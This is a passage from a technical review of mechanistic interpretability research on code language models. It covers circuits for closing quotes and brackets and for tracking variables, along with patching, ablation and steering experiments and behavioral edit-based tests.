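A Python string must end with the same quote character that opened it, either `"` or `'`. In this task, the opening quote shares a token with a parenthesis, as `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`.

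Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to opening quotes. One detects them and is positive for both `("` and `('`, while the other classifies them and is positive for `("` and negative for `('`. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening quote from any later position and copies the quote's type.

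Suppose the scaled attention score is 6 for the opening quote and 0 for 19 other tokens, and the classifier's value is +1 for `("`, −1 for `('` and 0 for everything else. The opening quote gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or about 95.5 percent, of the weight. The head outputs +0.955 for a double quote or −0.955 for a single quote, and the sign determines the closing token.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and performs the task almost perfectly. The two neurons respond to a fused token as a whole, so the circuit doesn't need to separate the parenthesis from the quote. But the description includes nothing that marks a string as closed. After `print('a')`, the old quote would still match the constant query and could skew the output, unless the head attends more to recent tokens. A lexer avoids this by leaving the string state at the closing quote.

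### Counting brackets with an average

The second task is to close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` sets a few entries of the residual stream that mark an opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 spreads its weight evenly over the context and averages these marks. It writes the result to a single entry of the residual stream, which serves as the nesting depth.
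3. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query and turns it into a yes-or-no answer. If the depth is low, nearly all the weight goes to an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that belongs to no token. If the depth is high, the head attends to real tokens and raises the probability of `]]`.

Yao and colleagues' proof also starts from an average, but their network subtracts closing brackets and corrects for the length of the text. The description of this circuit includes neither correction, which suggests two ways to fool it. Suppose the cutoff is an average of 0.15. These are the answers for some made-up contexts:

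| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two `[` | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two mistakes on inputs that played no part in finding it, and the model made both. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and a long enough nested list made it predict `]`. The second error also occurred in the complete model, before any pruning, and its size varied with the value of the depth entry. Successful predictions of this kind are unusually good evidence for a circuit.

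### Tracking the type of a variable

The third task comes closest to tracing where a variable's value comes from. The program first sets a variable to an empty set or an empty string, and the model later has to continue after the variable's name:

```python
current = set()     # later: current.add
current = ""        # later: current +=
```

A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the `set()` or `""` token that follows it, so that position holds both a name and a type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, finds the position with the same name and copies the type to the end of the text. *Assign and Add* found the same two-step lookup in a transformer trained on toy assignments, and here it arises in a model that also learns much else about Python.

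The link from the last `current` to `set()` is a data-flow edge. The variable is assigned only once, so matching names is enough to find its source, as in Wu and colleagues' programs. If the program first set `current` to `""` and then to `set()`, the name would match at both assignments, and the head would have to select the later one. If the second assignment were inside an `if`, either could be the source. Gao and colleagues don't report testing these cases.

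The three circuits differ in how completely they are understood:

| Circuit | Connections between its described parts and the model | Researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | confident |
| Brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | reasonably confident |
| Variable type | 100 | believe it from inspecting the circuit |

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the explanation of variable tracking as partial, though still useful for predicting the model's behavior.

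### Are the circuits really what the model uses?

Pruning shows that a circuit is sufficient for a task, since it still does the task with the rest of the model frozen. Gao and colleagues also showed that the circuits are necessary. When they removed only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance on the tasks dropped sharply.

Freezing nodes at their average has an advantage here over activation patching, which finds only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same name, so patching would miss the step that copies it. Heimersheim and Janiak had the same problem with heads 0.2 and 0.4, which didn't show up in their main patching experiments.

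But seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove components can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of an average.

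Drori (2026) raises a more specific objection in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. He then used the pruning algorithm to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentions a woman's name and with "is" if it mentions a man's. The algorithm found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can thus assemble a behavior from parts that the model normally uses for something else.

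Drori also found pruned circuits that generalized differently from the full model. The task was to predict the pronoun in sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where it refers to the first name. He pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the opposite gender of the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits nearly always chose the wrong pronoun.

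These results don't carry over directly to the Python circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to averages did, though he suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. Still, his experiments show that a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough evidence on its own. The bracket circuit has the best support because its predicted error also appeared in the unpruned model. A similar test for variable tracking would be to assign the variable twice and check whether the full model makes the mistakes the circuit predicts.

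### What single weights respond to

Researchers found all these circuits by starting from a task they chose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead start from individual feed-forward weights and test when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, find the positions where the model's predictions change most, and show these to a language model. The language model writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to describe the positions, and the best one is used as the weight's explanation.

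The score checks the explanation in both directions:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the function is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

The inverse is the same quantity with the weight active only where the function is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the function is true brings the loss down to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only elsewhere gives 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75 and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. In the strictest version of the test, the average score has to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text:

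| Model | Interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

One weight in the Python model matters almost only at `import` and `from`. Most explanations concern a single token or its immediate neighbors, and none tracks a state such as being inside an open string. Earlier tokens matter for one weight in the string-closing circuit, which lowers the probability of a closing quote while a string is still open. Functions that used only the current token scored at best −0.98, because a quote mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Functions that could also use up to eight previous tokens reached 0.83.

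The lack of longer-range explanations may be partly due to the method. The language model receives only eight tokens on either side of each position, and the sampled weights all come from feed-forward parts, not from attention, which moves information between positions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest letting the functions refer to a parser's state, which would directly test whether any weight depends on a position in the syntax tree.

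### How far this amounts to a syntax tree

When a parser reaches the end of `total = f([[4, 7`, it has an assignment, a call and two lists open. This structure determines both which closing bracket must come next and where the statement can end. The circuits in the sparse models instead each compute a single fact. One represents the type of quote by a sign, another represents the nesting of lists by an amount, and a third copies the variable's type. As described, none of them takes its input from a shared representation of the program.

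The experiments favor small circuits because each task has only two possible answers and pruning keeps as few nodes as possible. If a model built a syntax tree, pruning would discard all of it except the part needed to choose between `]` and `]]`. Finding a small circuit therefore doesn't rule out a syntax tree elsewhere in the model.

The error on long lists is stronger evidence because it occurs in the full model. A list's length doesn't change its place in the syntax tree, so a model that used a correct tree to choose brackets wouldn't make this mistake. The model instead chooses brackets using a quantity that usually rises with nesting, and if it also represents the tree, that representation doesn't correct the error.

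### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making models wider improves both circuit size and predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, so the value of these circuits depends largely on whether dense models work in similar ways.

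There is some evidence that dense models use similar circuits. Dense models about as capable as the sparse one also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they average over brackets too. The docstring circuit was found in a dense model, and Heimersheim and Janiak had some early success finding similar circuits in small models with feed-forward layers.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate hidden states between it and an existing four-layer dense model. During training, a run could start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and the output had to match the dense model's. The researchers then changed one entry in the sparse model, translated the change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's hidden states.

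When a string began with a double quote, changing the entry for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close it with a single quote. The second test used an entry that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. This entry represents the kind of statement the current line belongs to, which is closer to a node in a syntax tree. Changing it after `return True` made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

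These tests show that the dense model's output responds to the translated changes, but not that it computes the quote type in the same steps as the sparse model. Some of the similarity between the models comes from training, which pushes the sparse model to imitate the dense one.

Two later methods start from the dense model's own weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. The training aims for only a few pieces to matter for any given input. It also requires the output to be preserved when an adversary removes the other pieces in the most damaging combination, which makes it harder to get the right answer through a convenient choice of deletions, as Drori's nonsense circuit did. The pieces in the attention layers usually span several heads, so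 a circuit whose units are whole heads, like the docstring circuit, may divide the computation in the wrong places. The researchers trace two behaviors in detail, one of which is closing brackets.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A · B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. Researchers can remove these units one at a time, much as Gao and colleagues removed nodes, without training a new model. On tasks that included docstrings, the resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from competing methods to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity. The method works on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but most experiments replace only one feed-forward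 matrix. Such an experiment would leave the heads that carry argument names through the docstring circuit dense, so it can't show whether a larger model uses the same steps.

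## Interventions on heads and layers in pretrained models

The circuits in sparse models are easy to follow because researchers trained those models to have few connections. Models trained for general use are densely connected, which makes them harder to follow. CodeLlama-7B, which several studies of code examine, has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. Researchers usually change one part of such a model while it runs and measure the effect on the output, rather than try to explain a whole prediction. Most of these experiments concern brackets or the values and types of variables.

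### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its output with its average output. If the model then fails a task, the component mattered for it, but perhaps only in a general way, because later layers can fail on any unusual input. If the model's performance doesn't change, another component may have compensated for the loss. A common control is to ablate random components from the same layers.

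Activation patching, as in the toy-model experiments, copies an activation from one run, the donor, into another. Its effect can be partial, so researchers often measure it on a scale. Suppose one program sets `a = 3` and prints `a`, and the donor sets `a = 5`. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the softmax turns into a probability. If LD is the logit of 5 minus the logit of 3, the effect of the patch is

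recovery = (LD after patching − LD before) / (LD of the donor − LD before)

*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of conditional rules in prompts, uses this measure. If LD is −4 in the first program, +6 in the donor and +1 after patching, recovery is 5/10, or 0.5, and the model's answer has already changed to 5. High recovery shows that the activation carries much of the information that distinguishes the two programs.

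Steering adds a vector to the hidden states, usually the average difference between the hidden states for two sets of prompts. If the output changes as intended, the vector can control the behavior. The model may still not use that direction without steering, since a long enough vector can push it into a state that no real input produces.

No single method is enough to establish that a circuit produces a behavior. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Studies of pretrained models on code have so far met only part of this standard.

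### Two heads that follow open parentheses

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, gave CodeLlama-7B 168 unfinished lines such as this one:

```python
#print a string 12
print(str(str(12
```

The right continuation is `)))`, a single token for this model. The comment shows that the number is complete, so no more digits are needed. Other prompts contain `list`, `set` or `tuple` and have up to 12 opening parentheses, some of which may already be closed.

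The model was always right when the next token had to be `))` or `))))`, but only 76.2 percent of the time when it had to be `)))`. All the failures were on prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, while the prompts that needed `))))` had at most eight. The model therefore seems to have trouble with many opening parentheses rather than with the token `)))`.

To find the components responsible, the researchers used the logit lens. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, which gives the component's direct contribution to the score of each token. Two heads stood out, L30H0 (head 0 in layer 30, counting from zero) and L27H24. Both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, but they write different things:

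| Correct token | L30H0 promotes | L27H24 promotes |
|---|---|---|
| `))` | `))` | `))` |
| `)))` | `)))` | `))` |
| `))))` | `))))` | `))` |

L27H24 therefore helps the model produce the right answer when two parentheses are missing and hinders it otherwise. Anyone who saw only the attention weights would have concluded that both heads had the same function.

Attending to the innermost open call isn't enough to produce the right number, because the head's output must also depend on how many open calls enclose that one. L30H0 may only copy this depth from the hidden state at the innermost `str`, which could already contain it because the enclosing calls all open earlier. The study can't confirm this because it includes no interventions on the model.

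### When noisy components outweigh reliable ones

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and added an intervention. Its prompts need one to four closing parentheses. All seven models were right every time on prompts that needed one or two, but most did badly on three and four, and the four GPT-2 models never got four right.

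The researchers checked which of the four tokens every head and many neurons promoted most. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70 percent accurate for exactly one of the four tokens, six for two, and only L30H0 for all four. A head that always promotes `))` is perfectly accurate whenever `))` is correct, so the 27 heads may not count anything. L30H0 was right almost every time, more often than the full model, which averaged 96 percent.

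Neurons are even less selective. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. For neuron 11 in layer 19, a positive coefficient promotes both `)))` and `))))`, and a negative one promotes `)`. The coefficient averaged +1.29 when four parentheses were missing and −1.04 when one was. The neuron can distinguish many missing parentheses from few, but not three from four. Rai and colleagues found no component that promoted a token only when it was correct, so the model's answer is the sum of many imprecise contributions.

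They conclude that models have a sound mechanism but make mistakes when noisy components outweigh it. Their method for correcting this, RASTEER, ranks heads first by how many of the four tokens they handle, then by how precisely and completely they promote the right ones. It multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on both the three- and four-parenthesis tasks. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 percent on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

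Amplifying 20 heads did little harm to performance on other programming tasks. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, CodeLlama solved one fewer than before, Pythia-6.9b one more and Llama2-7b nine more. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The repair shows that the models contain a correct signal that is too weak to decide the output, but it is only indirect evidence that noise causes the errors. A direct test would remove the noisy components and leave the reliable ones at their normal strength. The jumps from 0 to 100 percent are less impressive than they look because the prompts for each task differ only in a three-digit number, so a change that fixes one will probably fix all 150 in the test set. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may exaggerate the effect.

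In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough for near-perfect accuracy, so ablating one set might have no visible effect. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell from about 100 to 4 percent when ten well-chosen heads were amplified together with five that a patching search had identified as important at earlier positions. A head can therefore be necessary for a task at its normal strength and still sharply reduce accuracy when amplified.

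None of the parentheses in these prompts are already closed, so counting the opening ones is enough. Neither study tested a comment with unmatched parentheses. Such a test would show whether L30H0 makes the same mistake as the bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model.

### Fetching the value of a variable

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest such experiment on variables in a large pretrained model, reported in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. They gave LLaMA-13B short arithmetic problems with two variables and looked for the components that bring the value of `x` to the last token, where the model computes the answer.

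Components that carry the value of `x` are easy to confuse with components that carry the finished answer, because both change when `x` changes. Davies and colleagues separated them with two patching tests. Suppose the original problem is `x = 42`, `y = 31`, `x + y`, and the answer is 73:

| Donor problem | Donor's answer | Result if the components carry `x` | Result if they carry the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
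| `x = 62`, `y = 31`, `x + y` | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| `x = 42`, `y = 31`, `x - y` | 11 | 73 | 11 |

The search gave each of 1,640 components, all the heads and feed-forward parts, a weight that set how much of the donor's activation to mix in. It then adjusted the weights to pass both tests with as few patched components as possible. The result was nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and the feed-forward part of layer 27. On new problems, these were the success rates in percent, counting only the first digit of the answer:

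| Patched components | Change of value | Change of operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 91 |
| Ten found with the value test alone | 93 | 11 |
| Ten found with both tests | 84 | 82 |

On its own, the value test selected ten feed-forward parts in later layers, which probably carry the computed result. The ten components from the full search also scored 84 and 91 percent on multiplication, which the search had not used. This is good evidence that they deliver a value for whatever operation follows.

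It is weaker evidence about how the model finds that value. The tests change the number or the operation, but not the name `x` or the line it is on, so heads that fetched the first number in the prompt would pass too. The toy model of Wu and colleagues kept using a shortcut based on line numbers alongside real tracing, so it is worth testing for a positional shortcut here. The search also covered only what components write at the last token, so it would miss any earlier step that links the name to its value.

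### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models link entities to attributes in prompts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label called a binding ID. The hidden states at "Alice" and "Paris" would both contain ID 0, and those at "Bob" and "Rome" ID 1. To answer a question about Alice, the model would select the attribute with the same ID.

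They tested this by swapping the positions of the two attributes' activations. If the model looked up attributes by position, it would now place Alice in Rome. It still paired Alice with Paris, because the ID had moved with the city. In other experiments, they changed the ID and left the attribute alone. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

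*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) revised this account. It found that a small set of directions encodes the order in which the pairs appear, and that changing this encoding changes which attribute the model retrieves. The IDs would then be something like "first pair" and "second pair".

Order alone isn't enough when there are many pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten tasks and found that this positional signal works for pairs near the beginning or end of the context but becomes blurred in the middle. The models compensate with two more precise signals. A lexical mechanism finds "Paris" through the name bound to it, "Alice", and a reflexive mechanism follows a direct pointer to "Paris".

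The heads involved also differ between model families. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which examines bindings that change, concludes that the way queries and keys work together in a Gemma model doesn't carry over to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the keys matter most. The comparison is tentative because the Llama model may simply be weak at the task.

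The most important case for programs is rebinding, where a variable gets a new value. In sentences like the ones above, each person gets one city, but `total` in `sum_positive` can get several values. Labels that link a name to each of its values don't determine which value is current, and neither does the lexical mechanism, since the name matches at every assignment. These studies show how models associate names with values, which is part of tracing a variable, but not how they handle assignments that depend on a branch.

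### Restoring a wrong type

Python and TypeScript let programmers leave out a variable's type, and a model can be used to predict it. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) took real programs for which a model predicted the right type and edited them until it predicted the wrong one. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other type annotations, without changing what the program does. In one example, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

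For the three base models, the prompt puts the code that follows the gap before the point where the model writes the type, so a decoder can use the whole function, including the operations on the variable. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token before and after the edits, and added this vector to the hidden states of new failing programs. Across five models, steering in the later middle layers corrected 50 to 60 percent of the wrong TypeScript predictions when all kinds of edit were allowed, and up to 80 percent when the edits only renamed types. Adding solved examples to the prompt had almost no effect.

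An earlier version of the study, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), compared the vectors with random ones. These are the shares of wrong Python predictions that steering corrected in StarCoderBase-7B:

| Edit | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 84% | 7% |
| Deleted annotations | 49% | 11% |
| Renamed variables | 20% | 11% |
| All kinds of edit | 50% | 10% |

Steering worked much better here than in Vasson and colleagues' experiments on variable roles, where the role directions worked only slightly better than random ones. A vector averaged over programs with many different types can't contain the type of a particular variable, so the rest of the model must supply it. Vectors from Python or TypeScript also worked in the other language. In StarCoderBase-1B, a TypeScript vector corrected 85 percent of the Python errors caused by renamed types, compared with 90 percent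 for a Python vector.

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which unusual-looking code fails to activate. The results for renamed variables support this least, since steering did only nine percentage points better there than random vectors. Yet renaming is the best test of whether a model infers a type from how the program uses a variable, because it removes the hint in the name. Most of the models were also trained on the original files, so steering may work partly by helping a model recall a file it has seen. Repeating the experiment with code written after the models were trained would show whether it does.

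### When names contradict the code

A name can also mislead a model about what a program does. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In a simplified example, the matching version describes a test for even numbers and checks `n % 2 == 0`. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the description, and the third keeps "even" but changes the `0` to `1`. Four models had to predict the output. The percentages of correct answers were:

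| Model | Matching | Changed name or comment | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading name or comment implied. The drops overstate the problem in everyday code, because the researchers kept only examples that created a conflict for at least one model.

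They then patched hidden states between the matching and conflicting versions, one token and one layer at a time. Recovery was highest in three places:

| Patched position | Typical best layer | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| Selected tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are close to what any model would give, because replacing the changed word in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, and replacing the last token's hidden state near the end nearly copies the answer. The middle row is more informative. It covers only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3, and the median run had one such token. In one example with Qwen2.5, the effect of "odd" appeared first at that word, then at the `0` in the code, and finally at the last token, so information from the description had reached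 a token of the code.

When the models wrote unit tests for the same functions, conflicts lowered the share of correct assertions by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. The patches worked in the same order, with an additional stage at tokens of the half-written assertion. The experiment shows where the conflicting information goes but not which heads move it, and Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest identifying those heads next.

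### Branches and loops

None of this work causally traces how a pretrained model follows a branch or a loop. Abdelsalam and colleagues mention conditions and loop bounds only as topics their method could cover. The closest attempt is still Chen and colleagues' comparison of loops with their written-out versions.

*Test, then Route* traces conditional rules that are written as instructions in a prompt rather than as `if` statements in code. It patches the hidden state of the last token in each layer and records whether the model's choice between two labels flips. A flip counts only if the two labels together still have at least 30 percent of the probability, which excludes patches that merely break the model. This can show in which layers each part of the decision has reached the last token. A program branch is harder to trace because its result usually affects variables that the program reads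 later.

The same design would work for `sum_positive`. Changing `>` to `<` on line 4 replaces one grammar token, and the result for `[3, -1, 4]` changes from 7 to −1. Patching later tokens one by one would show where the model combines the condition with the update on line 5. Patching the loop's range in the same way would test how the model handles loops.

### How many components to search

Even a careful search can produce different results depending on its settings. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) searched for the components behind code models' preference for Python. They measured this preference as the probability of tokens that open Rust, C# or PHP code minus the probability of tokens that open Python code.

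The researchers ablated each component, kept the ones with the largest effect and patched their activations from a run in the other language into a run on a Python prompt. They then reduced the set to the fewest components that gave 90 percent of the full effect. They counted this smaller set as a circuit only if patching it moved the model towards the other language significantly more than patching 30 random sets of the same size did.

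With the 12 strongest components as candidates, only one of 15 combinations of base model and language, CodeLlama with Rust, yielded such a circuit. With 40 candidates, that combination and five others did. A researcher who tried only 12 would have concluded that the preference is spread throughout the model, while one who tried only 40 might have reported several circuits. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of numbers of candidates.

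Most of the components that survived the reduction were feed-forward parts. Attention heads were among the candidates but rarely survived. The bracket and variable studies emphasize heads instead. The tasks may explain the difference, since copying a value from an earlier line requires attention, while choosing between languages may not.

The choice of prompts mattered even more. The gap between the Python and other-language prompts was 1.5 to 1.8 on a scale with a maximum of 2 for the main prompts, but at most 0.012 for functions from real programs. The main prompts end with a line such as `# language: python`, so the larger gap mostly measures whether the model follows the label. Without a label, there was still a preference for Python in 12 of 15 combinations, but it was much smaller.

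Patching some circuits that passed the significance test made the model more likely to write Python, the opposite of the intended effect. In every such case, the search had found no smaller set and returned all its candidates. Judging a circuit therefore requires the direction of its effect and its size as well as statistical significance.

Steering changed the most likely next token to the other language in nine of 45 combinations, often with vectors so strong that the output became repetitive. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) had more success in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, where vectors greatly increased the use of the target language or library in three models, often even when the prompt asked for the opposite. Much of the difference may be because they changed the hidden states of whole layers, while Kumar and colleagues changed the outputs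 of selected components.

### Heads with the right attention pattern

Attention studies often choose heads by what they attend to and assume that these heads do the work. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the assumption on four tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters. One task is called variable binding, but its prompts are English sentences like those about Alice and Bob, not code. Xu selected the five heads that attended most to the right city and ablated them. For comparison, Xu also ablated the heads that attend to the previous token:

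| Model | Normal accuracy | Without heads that attend to the city | Without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.0% | +37.4 points | −5.8 points |
| OLMo 1B | 79.0% | −26.6 points | −32.0 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91.0% | −9.2 points | −37.6 points |

In Pythia, removing the five heads whose attention pattern appeared right made the model perform much better. Four of them mainly attend to the first token, and they gave the wrong city almost as much weight as the right one. Excluding such heads from the selection produced a set that Pythia's performance did depend on. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it discarded heads that contributed to the task. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model relied mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree.

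Zhao and Du's heads for variables have passed part of this test, since switching off the strongest ones lowered the models' performance. Nobody has checked most of the heads in the attention counts on syntax trees. Xu's result is a reason to ablate heads one by one, because a group can include some that help and others that interfere.

### Whether heads recur across training runs

If CodeLlama were retrained on the same data from a different random start, the function of head 0 in layer 30 probably wouldn't be tied to that position, but a similar head might appear elsewhere. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how similar heads are across training runs of small GPT-style models. They trained most designs 50 times and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design five times. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another run with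 the most similar attention weights.

In one eight-layer design, the average head similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Similarity was generally lowest in the middle layers, and longer prompts lowered it further. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to affect the model's output more than other heads in the same layer. Training with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made heads considerably more consistent.

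The nine heads that Davies and colleagues found are in layers 11 to 19 of 40, roughly the region where small models vary most. L30H0 is near the end of CodeLlama, and heads near the end of the small models recurred more reliably. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the models in the stability experiments were far smaller and two heads can perform the same function with different attention weights.

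The residual stream varied much less between runs than the heads did. Findings about what the hidden states contain at a given depth may therefore carry over to other models more easily than lists of heads. The experiments on misleading names are consistent with this because patches worked at similar depths in all four models.

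## Tests that change the program or only its appearance

Ablation and patching require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers rarely get for the strongest models. A behavioral test needs only the model's answers, which the researcher compares before and after editing a program. If the model tracks the program's structure, its answer should stay the same when an edit preserves the program's behavior and change correctly when an edit alters it. Vasson and colleagues tested their probes with both kinds of edit, while the studies below examine what models write.

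One kind of edit is not enough. A model that recognized `sum_positive` by its name and ignored the body would give the same answer after every edit to the body, so it would look perfectly stable. A test therefore needs a pair like this one, where the first version renames `total` and the second moves the update out of the branch:

```python
def sum_positive(xs):        # total renamed
    kv = 0
    for x in xs:
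        if x > 0:
            kv += x
    return kv

def sum_positive(xs):        # update moved
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            pass
        total += x
    return total
```

For `[3, -1, 4]`, the renamed version still returns 7, but the second version returns 6 because it also adds the −1. A model's two answers suggest how it reached them:

| Answer after renaming | Answer after the move | Likely explanation |
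|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | it follows the assignments and the branch |
| 7 | 7 | it relies on the function's name or a familiar pattern |
| not 7 | 6 | it needs the familiar variable name |
| not 7 | neither 6 nor 7 | unfamiliar code throws it off in general |

The input must also make the two versions return different results. With `[3, 4]`, both return 7, so the second edit tests nothing. Renaming must also be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes renaming, which replaces a name with the same new name everywhere, from scrambling, which draws a new name for each occurrence. Scrambling cuts the data-flow edges, so a wrong answer on scrambled code wouldn't count against the model.

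### Choosing the operator after a swap

Some edits preserve a program's behavior but change which token is correct at one point. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, used two of these on Java code. A block swap exchanges the two branches of an `if`, so the condition has to be reversed:

```java
if (a == b) { return true; }  else { return false; }
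if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

An operand swap turns `low <= high` into `high >= low`. In both cases the researchers hid the operator and asked the model to fill it in, first in the original and then in the edited version. They had 1,425 block swaps and 9,126 operand swaps. These are the percentages of correct operators:

| Model | Block swap, original | Block swap, edited | Block swap, both right | Operand swap, both right |
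|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 48.12 | 29.01 | 1.88 | 10.40 |
| CodeBERT | 84.64 | 63.65 | 59.04 | 86.83 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 87.97 | 68.34 | 65.19 | 90.66 |

A model that always chose the same operator would never get both versions right, and RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text, almost never got both right. When local variables were given uninformative names, the share of block-swap samples in which GraphCodeBERT got both versions right fell only to 64.64 percent. In 55 percent of the block-swap samples, neither version of the condition appeared in the training corpus, and GraphCodeBERT still got both right in 53 percent of those.

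Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models learned some of the code's meaning from its text alone. The test supports this only for the link between a condition and the block right after it. For example, if that block creates a missing object, the condition is probably `== null`, whichever branch the block came from. A model could learn this without connecting the condition to the `else`. The rest of the block seems to matter, since GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 31 percent of cases when given only the ten tokens after the operator, and in 55 percent when given fifty.

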